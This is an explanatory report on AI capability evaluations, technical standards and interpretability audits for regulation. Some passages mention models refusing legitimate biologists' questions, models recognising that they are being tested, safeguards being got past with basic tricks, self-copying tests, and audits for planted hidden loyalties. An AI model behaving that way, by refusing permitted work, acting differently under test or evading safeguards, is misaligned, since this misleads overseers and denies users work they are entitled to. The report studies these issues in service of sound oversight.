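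On the four-level scale, ARC's test was close to "usable" for ARC's own staff but only partly specified for an official. OpenAI's report gave no success rate or margin of error for the self-copying tasks, and the company had not named a score that would delay the release. The comparison with search engines provided a kind of human baseline, but the same experts used both tools, so it gave little indication of how a beginner would fare. Officials also did not have the model. Biden's order would soon call for repeatable evaluations, but nobody could have repeated this one without OpenAI's permission.

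People also used the basic words differently. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators who ask for a "capability evaluation" want to know whether a system is safe to release, while a company thinking of buying it wants to know whether it can do a job. In the AI Act, the EU's legislators used "evaluation" to mean both measuring how powerful a model is and looking for risks. When NIST asked for comments on carrying out Biden's order, Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, replied that there were few authoritative definitions of evaluation, red teaming or benchmarking, and urged NIST to write some.

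### What zero successes can prove

ARC's result was negative, and negative results are the ones officials would most like to rely on. But if a model fails a task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be well above zero, because a model that occasionally succeeds may fail every time by chance.

If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, testers find the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. This upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. The last column of the table shows what a success rate at this limit would mean for someone who can try the task repeatedly.

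| Failures in a row, no successes | Highest true success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 50 further tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 6% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |

Even 50 failures in a row are little reassurance if a criminal can retry cheaply and needs only one success. They are more reassuring if each failure is expensive or likely to attract the police.

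OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, a later model, scored 0% on self-copying tasks across 100 trials. By the formula, this puts the ceiling on its success rate at about 3%, but only if the trials were independent attempts at equally hard tasks. If the 100 trials were spread evenly over ten quite different tasks, each task would have had ten attempts and a ceiling of 26%. The automated grader also passed a few attempts that staff found to be failures when they checked by hand. In one, the model had set up a web server that looked right from outside but had no language model behind it.

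Weak elicitation misleads testers more than a small sample does. Imagine a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time with a bare instruction, and 30% of the time when someone gives it better tools and has it check its work. Testers who run it 20 times with the bare instruction have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, from which they would correctly calculate a ceiling of 14% on its success rate. But that ceiling applies only to their set-up, and someone who stole the model could use the better one. Running the weak set-up another thousand times would only make the testers more confident in an estimate that is too low.

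Elicitation can have a large effect on test results. In January 2024, Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* collected several examples. One group had found that small changes in prompt formatting shifted the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that relabelling the options in a multiple-choice test from (A) to (1) could change a score by about 5 points. Google's Gemini Ultra had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad exam, with a new prompting method, but GPT-4 was ahead when testers took the majority of 32 answers to each question. Days later, Microsoft took the record with another prompting method. The choice of prompt can similarly decide whether a model seems to fall below a danger threshold.

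Testers can probably remove much of this noise by training the model on a few similar questions, but ARC did not have permission to do this. Models released since 2023 are still sensitive to the format of a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring it is when a model fails a test for a dangerous ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests of behaviour can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one. Luca Righetti, as quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), argues that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping an amateur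 build a weapon.

These positions are closer than they seem. Righetti's inference is sound when the test is much easier than the crime and the testers are at least as good as the criminal at getting results from the model. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through laboratory work. But once models pass the easy tests, as they now generally do in biology, testers need harder ones, and a model could just as well fail a hard test because the testers didn't bring out its full ability.

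### Staff and access

Outside testing also needs people who know how to do it, and the British government had almost none when it set up its taskforce. In June 2023 the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). Rajkumar had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join in April.

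Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, measured its growth by its staff's combined years of experience, which had risen from 3 to more than 50 by early September. The total was 150 by 30 October, according to the second report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). In that report, Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government the hardest challenge, because companies paid far more. Years of experience are a generous measure, since a year of work on image recognition counts as much as a year spent designing tests for dangerous abilities. Later headcounts are more informative. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May there were more than 30.

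The AI safety field supplied a good part of this. The early recruits included people from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, three research groups that had worked on the problem before ChatGPT, and others from DeepMind and Microsoft. ARC Evals became a partner for the tests before the Bletchley summit, and Christiano joined the advisory board alongside the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The field was better prepared for this than for drafting a law. It had no finished test to give the government, but it had people who could start building one within weeks.

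Getting access to the companies' models took longer. Several companies promised the taskforce early access in June 2023, but its staff were still working out the arrangements at the end of October. At Bletchley, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to cooperate on safety testing. By spring 2024 the government had tested one unreleased model, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In April the institute also tested several public models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and autonomy, and found that even basic tricks could get around their safeguards.

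The institute's staff worked hard on elicitation, including on the software that turns a model into an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). They said this software ranked among the top three entries on a public benchmark for AI assistants. They also released Inspect, their program for running evaluations, free to the public.

The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has tested frontier models since November 2023. In early 2024, models could do just over 10% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and the figure later reached 50%, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Officials can use this comparison even if nobody agrees on exactly how dangerous the models are, because the same team gave similar tasks to successive models.

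The United States created an AI Safety Institute within NIST and agreed in April 2024 to coordinate its testing with the British institute's. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025. The companies' agreements were voluntary, so an institute could report a problem but not force a company to delay a model.

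Outsiders sometimes read more into private testing than the testers intended. Beth Barnes, the head of METR (formerly ARC Evals), wrote that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop the science. A politician who heard that an independent group had tested GPT-4 could easily have assumed that the group had audited it.

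### The call for a science of evals

Apollo's January 2024 post is the clearest statement of what testers thought was missing. Companies had begun to tie their safety policies to evaluations, and Apollo expected laws to do the same. If a test result kept a valuable model off the market, the company might challenge it in court, and Apollo did not think existing methods would withstand that challenge.

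Apollo's post compares model evaluation with aviation. In the early 1900s, pioneers were mainly trying to get aircraft to fly reliably. From about 1920 to 1950, companies, academics and governments agreed on basic standards, and after about 1960 regulators had detailed rules supported by statistics. Apollo placed tests for dangerous abilities near the start of this path. In a mature field, testers could say exactly what a test measures, what share of possible situations it covers, whether a second team would get the same result and how well it predicts the behaviour of future models. They might be able to guarantee that a bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000 normal uses. Apollo asked funders and AI companies to pay for research on these questions.

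The comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer shows that a wing holds up within a known range of temperatures and speeds, and airlines then stay inside that range. Language models meet far more varied conditions, and some users try to make them misbehave. Governments can also sometimes act on less science. If testers can show a model breaking into a well-defended network even once, nobody has to calculate an upper bound. Apollo's case is strongest for models that pass, because companies and officials will treat "we tested it and found nothing" as good news whatever caveats the testers include.

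Researchers who had studied measurement for longer welcomed the post but thought it paid too little attention to history. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported Apollo's overall message and added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". That July, Burden (2024) argued similarly, and at much greater length, in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that psychologists have spent more than a century measuring abilities they cannot observe directly, and that people who test AI have mostly ignored their work.

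Burden's central distinction is between performance and capability. Performance is a score on a particular set of tasks, such as solving 80% of some mazes. The score means little unless one knows how hard the mazes were. A capability is something like the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which stays the same when the testers choose different mazes. Psychologists estimate such limits with item response theory, which assigns each question a difficulty and finds the level at which a person usually succeeds. They also check for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers think it measures.

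He applied this to tests for dangerous abilities and found them too narrow. Writing an attack on a computer system draws on the same skills as defending one, so he thought testers should look for the circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour. He also thought red teaming had become endless, because developers retrain the model after each discovery and the testers then have to start again with what is effectively a new system.

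The complaint about neglect is largely justified. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already described proposals from the 2000s for a "Psychometric AI", and *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) made the case again three months before Apollo's post. Apollo credited researchers on fairness and bias with years of evaluation work and suggested borrowing statistical habits from physics. But it said little about psychology, even though psychologists have spent longer studying whether a test measures the right thing.

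The older methods might not have helped an official in 2023, however. Burden himself warned against simply giving human tests to machines. Computer programs have beaten most people at a standard IQ puzzle since the 1990s without being intelligent in any broader sense. Item response theory normally estimates how hard a question is from the answers of a large, stable population, but there were only a few frontier models, and they changed every few months. Someone would have had to adapt the methods first, which would have taken research that few people were doing.

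Some of this has happened since. The British institute's "apprentice-level" tasks are a step towards measuring difficulty, and so is the now common practice of describing a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. But progress has been uneven. Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 papers in 2025 and identified six traditions of AI evaluation, whose researchers often overlook one another's work. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) concluded that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits together still fell short of a robust system of evaluation. *Measurement Without Validity* (August 2026) found that construct validity still got limited attention.

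### Novices in a laboratory

The most careful test so far of a human baseline is in biology. Frontier models outperform experts on several written tests of biological knowledge, so companies and governments worried that an amateur could use a model to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people in a real laboratory.

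Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' biological safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks were harmless but resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

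The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. This difference is too small to mean anything, since two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The study found some signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

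The trial had less statistical power than planned because the tasks turned out to be so hard. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large effect for beginners using the models of mid-2025, and it shows that the experts had overestimated how much the models would help. It does not show that AI gave no help.

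Elicitation matters here too, because two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have commented on it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners had trouble spotting the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it's easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it. A trained biologist, or a beginner with better software, might have got much more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

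The trial is more useful to officials as an example of method than as evidence about current systems. It had a control group, a measure of success fixed in advance, and judges who did not know which group they were judging, all of which the weapons test of GPT-4 lacked. But its results did not appear until February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then companies had released newer models. A regulator with a few weeks to review a model could not wait for such a trial, but could use one to check whether the quicker tests predict anything.

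### What a result should trigger

World leaders at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evaluation gap" between how models do in tests before release and how useful or dangerous they prove in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that reliable testing before release had become harder since the first edition. One reason is that recent models often recognise that they are being tested.

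Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. This is a workable answer to the problem of upper bounds, because a company can act without proving that the model is dangerous or claiming that it is safe. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the danger from complete beginners was probably smaller than feared at that point. But the companies did not have its results yet, and the main drawback of their caution was that the models refused some questions from legitimate biologists.

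An official who wants to turn such a practice into a rule still has to set the threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, and says a core challenge is justifying the choice of abilities and thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluation results alone cannot express risk. The same score implies a different level of risk for a model that only vetted laboratories can use than for one that anybody can download. Companies now use evaluations to decide when their safeguards apply, but they often publish too little detail for outsiders to check the decision.

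SB 1047 would have run into this problem at its first step, when the developer had to certify that a model had no hazardous capability. This might have been easy for a model well behind the frontier, but behavioural tests could not have supported such a certificate for a new and stronger one. The British institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as "safe". Some researchers, including Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, want to put the burden of proof on developers anyway, as regulators do in other high-risk industries. Developers would then need more evidence than failed attempts to elicit the capability, perhaps including evidence from inspecting the model's internals.

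The practical side of testing has advanced considerably since 2023. Governments have staff, software and some access to unreleased models, and they have tested several generations of models, so this part has reached the "tested" level. Testers know less about what the results predict. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed predicting real-world behaviour and worst-case risks from laboratory tests among its main challenges. Thresholds are at best specified, mostly by the companies whose models they would restrict. If Congress passes any of the three federal bills from late 2026, the new regulator's staff will have to decide which test results count as dangerous.

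## Writing technical standards

Legislators often require "adequate" testing in the law and leave the details to a technical standard, a document that engineers can follow and inspectors can check products against. Without a standard, a regulator's staff could decide case by case whether a company has tested a model well enough, but the company would have to guess what they wanted, and two inspectors might reach opposite verdicts on the same tests. Ladders, Senator Graham's example, have such a standard. A committee has already agreed how much weight a ladder must hold and how to load it in a test, so an inspector doesn't have to decide what counts as safe.

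The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* says that judges also use standards when deciding whether an organisation has fallen short of its duties. Private nonprofits typically write these standards, and their members come mainly from industry. A government that relies on a standard therefore hands part of its rule-making to a committee it does not control.

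### Managing risk and measuring results

The ladder test is a performance standard, because the product must reach a stated result when tested by a stated method. Many other standards cover only how a company manages risk, requiring it to put someone in charge, list what could go wrong, keep records and review them regularly. An inspector can confirm all of this without learning whether the product is safe.

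A risk management standard for an AI model might require the developer to "define and document a method of testing for dangerous abilities". A performance standard might require that a version of the model fine-tuned for 40 listed tasks attempt each one 100 times and succeed no more than a stated number of times. (Both examples are invented.) A committee could have written the first standard quickly, but it would have needed to know which tasks matter and how many successes are too many to write the second, and testers in 2023 did not know this.

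Most of the guidance that existed in early 2023 was about managing risk. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework that January, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed in February with guidance on the same subject. NIST organised its framework around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework was written for all kinds of AI, from loan scoring to chatbots, and companies could choose whether to use it.

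NIST did address the field's main concern in general terms, advising developers to stop work safely where catastrophic risks were present until they could manage them sufficiently. But it offered no test for recognising such a risk and left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so two laboratories could have followed the framework faithfully and made opposite decisions about the same model. In 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI that included help with chemical and biological weapons among its 12 risks, but this too consisted of suggested actions. The Center for AI Policy later found that NIST also did not want to enforce anything.

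On the four-level scale, the framework was "usable" for a company that wanted to organise its risk management, while a performance standard for frontier models was only "named".

### Early calls for standards

People in the field had seen the need for standards years earlier. Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that standards could spread safety practices around the world where national laws fell short. International bodies had already spread computer security practices to nearly 160 countries this way. Standards are nominally voluntary, but governments can write them into laws and purchasing rules, and customers can insist on them.

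Cihon looked at the AI standards work at ISO and at the engineers' association IEEE. ISO's committees focused mostly on market efficiency and IEEE's on ethics. The leading AI laboratories that said they worried about larger risks were "conspicuously absent". Cihon did not expect the market to fill the gap, because customers put pressure on finished products but have little influence over how a laboratory does basic research. He recommended that laboratories hire or train people who understood standards work, and that researchers join the committees. They could also draft some standards independently and hand them to an international body later.

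Three years later, the field was still only recommending this. *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* (O'Keefe et al., 2022) renewed the call and listed practices that might be worth standardising ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). In the comments, Cihon welcomed the list but asked how many safety experts supported it, and suggested a regular survey to measure how mature each practice was. He also advised people to concentrate on the European standards bodies, since the EU's AI Act would depend on them. Another reader said that since Cihon's report they had hardly seen anything on the subject in the effective altruism community, where much of the field's discussion took place.

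A handful of people in AI safety did work on standards. Tony Barrett and colleagues wrote guidance on high-consequence risks in 2022, while NIST was still drafting its framework, and at least one AI safety researcher later joined the European committee. But laboratories had little reason to spare more people. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves cautioned that serving on a standards committee takes time away from research.

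The field also used the word "standard" loosely. *Safety standards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defined a safety standard as a policy that a laboratory agrees to follow or that the law imposes on it. In its example, a laboratory whose model could copy itself had to spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits before release. An inspector enforcing this rule would still have needed a second document explaining how to tell whether a model can copy itself. As late as September 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found general agreement that frontier AI needed standards, but little clarity about which type.

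### How a European standard gets written

The EU offers the best-documented case of a government asking for AI standards and waiting for them. Since 1985, European legislators have set essential requirements for many products and left the technical detail to standards bodies. They did the same in the AI Act for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure.

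1. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies. They may decline it.
2. A committee drafts the text. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21, with members from more than 20 countries who represent companies, researchers, consumers and campaign groups. They have to reach consensus, which commonly takes a year or more.
3. National standards bodies consult the public and send in comments and votes. This stage, the enquiry, normally lasts about 12 weeks.
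4. The committee works through the comments, and national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final text, normally over about eight weeks.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

Three years is normal for the whole process. The last step makes the standard a "harmonised" one and gives it legal force, because officials must then presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements of the law. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

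The Commission sent its request for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee began work on standards for requirements that legislators were still changing. The table shows what followed.

| Date | Event | Months since request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards | 0 |
| April 2025 | Original deadline passes | 23 |
| June 2025 | Commission issues a new request | 25 |
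| August 2025 | Second deadline passes | 27 |
| October 2025 | First draft, on quality management, goes to enquiry | 29 |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish that standard | 38 |
| October 2026 | Commission lists it in the Official Journal | 41 |

The second deadline was never realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) acknowledged significant delays, then gave the committee until 31 August, ten weeks away, to finish standards on ten subjects. It also allowed the committee two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the finished standards. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the standards bodies had already said in April that the work would probably run into 2026.

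The committee's secretariat explained the delay to national officials in a presentation, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said the subject was complex and new, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Cihon had recommended training people for this work. The standards consultant Adam Leon Smith said that the committee was one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements. The Commission had also told the committee not to build on international standards unless they fitted the Act's purpose and definitions.

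In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards with an exceptional measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. The quality management standard still went through a formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

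The delay in standards helped persuade the European Union to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems sold on their own, and a year later to those built into regulated products. The Commission first proposed tying the dates to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late standards and late preparations by national governments as reasons that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first high-risk requirements would have applied.

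The AI safety field does not deserve blame for this, because hiring software and credit scoring were never its main subject. The committee missed an ambitious deadline of 23 months and published its first standard after 38, which is close to the normal time. At that pace, anyone who wanted to give senators a finished standard in May 2023 would have had to start in about 2020, the year after Cihon's report.

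The first finished document is another management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, which covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. The drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public comment in July 2026, and those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. By October the quality management standard was still the only one in the Official Journal, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service.

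People outside the committee have also found its work hard to follow. In November 2026, after a complaint about the process, EU ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission. But she asked it to make sure the standards bodies became more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

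### A code written in nine months

The high-risk standards do not cover general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which legislators added to the Act late. The Act provided a quicker instrument for these models, a code of practice that companies could follow until standards existed. The Commission opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with about 1,000 participants and published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline set in the Act.

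The code was finished faster partly because independent experts wrote it. They took comments from companies, governments and campaigners over several drafts, but didn't need a consensus among national standards bodies. They could also borrow from the safety frameworks that leading laboratories had begun publishing in 2023. The AI safety field was well represented by then. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the four working groups, and one of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who two years earlier had been the British technology department's only frontier AI researcher.

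The chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most advanced models. A company that signs it must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must decide in advance what level of each risk it would accept, try seriously to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, and normally bring in outside evaluators. It must also report serious incidents, within two days in the most urgent cases. An official writing a standard in 2023 would have had to invent nearly all of these requirements.

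The code still leaves each company to set the hardest threshold, the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. It also has no list of tasks or minimum number of attempts that would let two inspectors reach the same result, so in practice it resembles a detailed risk management standard. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The code also has less legal effect than a harmonised standard. The Commission describes it as a comparable practical compliance tool, but the Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. A company can cite the code as evidence that it complies, but officials can still disagree. This is less comfortable for companies, but it may be better for the public while the methods are immature, because a regulator who finds a weakness in the code does not have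 to overcome a legal presumption.

By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. If it asked now, and the work took as long as it did for the quality management standard, the first standard would gain legal force in about May 2030. Researchers have started the groundwork. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares laboratories' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and recommends what a future standard for frontier AI could take from each.

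### Rules that outran technique

A standards committee cannot describe a method that nobody has invented, however fast it works. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) found requirements in policy texts from the EU, the United States and China that depended on techniques researchers did not yet have.

- In the AI Act, legislators wanted the data behind high-risk systems to have "appropriate statistical properties", with attention to possible bias. Researchers had no agreed definition of fairness to test the data against. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models also had to evaluate them under "standardised protocols", but for many risks no evaluation existed at all.
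- The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights promised people a say in how others use data about them. An outsider usually can't find out whether a model's training data included their data, and even someone who knows that it did can rarely tell how it affected the model.
- China's 2022 rules on synthetic media required "safe and controllable" technical safeguards, including for personal information. Researchers could get language models to reveal personal details with specially written prompts, and nobody had a robust defence.

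Some of the other examples are weaker. Biden's order required companies to report on very large training runs. Companies could easily do this, but officials could not check whether somebody had trained a large model in secret, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. The order also called for better ways to label and detect AI-generated content. Existing detectors often missed content without a watermark, but the government was asking for research and did not assume that the tool already existed.

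A vague requirement can also be deliberate. Legislators often demand a result before engineers know how to achieve it, hoping the demand will push them to find a way. Reuel and colleagues worry about the period before they do, when a badly designed rule may fail to make products safer while burdening researchers and small companies more than large ones. They asked for research aimed at specific rules and for more technical staff in government. Reuel later became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code.

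### The risk of starting too early

One defence of the field's slow start is that early standards would have locked in bad methods. Readers of the post by O'Keefe and colleagues raised several related concerns. One thought much of the measurement work had to come first. Another cited the "Protocol Wars" of the 1970s to 1990s, when standards bodies and governments backed rules for connecting computers that eventually lost to the internet's. A third feared that standards would slow the most responsible developers while the least responsible ignored them.

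For performance standards, the first two objections are convincing. Suppose a committee had adopted ARC's 2023 test of GPT-4, which involved no fine-tuning, as the official method. Companies could have kept passing their models under that weak set-up for years while criminals learned to get much more out of them. If the test had become a harmonised standard in the EU, officials would also have had to presume that those companies complied with the law, which could have been worse than having no standard.

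Cihon had a different reservation, that standards mainly spread good practice from the leading developers to everyone else and do not easily influence the leaders themselves. In 2023, the most worrying models came from a few leading companies.

Neither point rules out a standard for reporting tests, which could have required a developer to state which version of the model it tested, whether testers could fine-tune it, what tools they used, how many attempts they made at each task and who checked the grading. That would have filled the gaps in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 test without favouring any method. Medical journals have used a similar checklist, CONSORT, for clinical trials since 1996. Apollo Research made a similarly modest request when it asked NIST to define "evaluation" and "red teaming".

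A committee can also plan to replace its first edition quickly. CEN and CENELEC's 2025 measure would have them start on the next version of a standard as soon as they had published the first. People who worried that a standard would lock in immature methods could have asked for the same arrangement in 2020, then spent the next three years finding out which parts of a test they could agree on.

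## Examining a model's internals for an audit

Even a complete record of how a developer tested a model would cover only what the model did, and Chuck Schumer also wanted to know why it did it. Explainability was one of four goals in his June 2023 framework, which he drew up after months of talks with more than 100 developers, executives, scientists and advocates. Ezra Klein, who had been around some of those conversations, told 80,000 Hours that people had warned Schumer explainability might be impossible, but Schumer kept it in the framework.

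Schumer wanted users to get plain explanations, but he did not want to make companies open up their models. In the full speech, published in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he said that forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would stifle innovation and help America's adversaries. The easiest way to get plain explanations is to ask the model, but language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how they reached them, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

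An auditor is someone other than the developer who checks whether a model meets stated requirements. This is harder than explaining one answer, because the auditor wants to know whether the model would do something harmful in situations nobody has tried. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, could in principle help both the auditor and a user who wants one answer explained.

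Klein thought advocates could win a political fight for a level of interpretability that would make the leading systems "null and void", because companies did not know how to provide it. He thought this was a better way to slow AI down than asking for a pause, because a demand for a better product is easier to defend than a demand for delay. But he was sceptical about audits. He had talked to some of the auditors and was far from convinced that anyone understood the models well enough. He worried about "audit-washing", where a model passes an audit and everyone assumes it is safe.

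A strict rule would have blocked the leading systems only if the law had also said what counts as an explanation. Congress could easily have required "explainable" AI without defining it, and companies would then have paid someone to certify whatever they could produce, which is the audit-washing Klein feared.

### A claim that the problem was solved

Some lawmakers heard that researchers had already solved the "black box" problem. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told a Senate forum on 6 December that recent advances had "now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). The firm made almost the same claim in a letter to President Biden and in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* for a House of Lords committee. The Lords evidence said that recent advancements had "resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity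 of open-source models. The firm did not say which advances it meant. It was arguing against restrictions on open models, and the claim, if true, would have removed one of the main reasons for them.

The claim was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page by AI safety advocates at If Anyone Builds It, reports that Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Casado later conceded that it was false when pressed. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it and called the claim "clearly incorrect". As far as the advocates know, nobody involved has corrected the record with either government.

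The firm's argument also confused access with understanding. Anyone can download an open model and look at its weights, but these are billions of unlabeled numbers. By contrast, the engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could have explained what every number in their program meant. In January 2025, more than a year after Casado's statement, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities were still setting out the gaps in their knowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

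### Five things an auditor would need

Suppose an official wants to know whether a model secretly favours one country's interests when it gives policy advice. An auditor would need five things to answer this from the model's internals.

1. Access to the weights, or at least permission to run any analysis on them.
2. A method that detects the property in question. "Secretly favours" has to become something a tool can find, such as a pattern inside the model that becomes active when its advice starts to lean towards that country.
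3. Proof that the method works where the answer is known. Someone has to plant such a loyalty in some models and leave others clean, then see whether examiners can tell them apart.
4. Coverage of the whole model. If the method accounts for only a tenth of what happens inside, the loyalty may be in the rest.
5. A known rate of misses, so that the official can judge how much a clean result is worth.

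Law and security arrangements can provide the first of these. The other four depend on research.

### What researchers could see in 2023

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. This made neurons harder for researchers to interpret.

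A *feature* is a pattern of activity across many neurons that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as legal language. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that performs a small task, such as detecting an open quotation mark and closing it later.

Researchers separate the overlapping patterns by training a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It represents the activations from one place in the model as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the activations from those entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and the use of few entries. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate each entry and names it. Both the rebuilding and the naming can mislead an auditor, because the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly and each name is a guess.

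In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers used this method on a one-layer language model. They separated the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. This was an advance on looking at neurons one by one, but GPT-3, then three years old, had 96 layers and about 4.7 million such neurons, more than 9,000 times as many.

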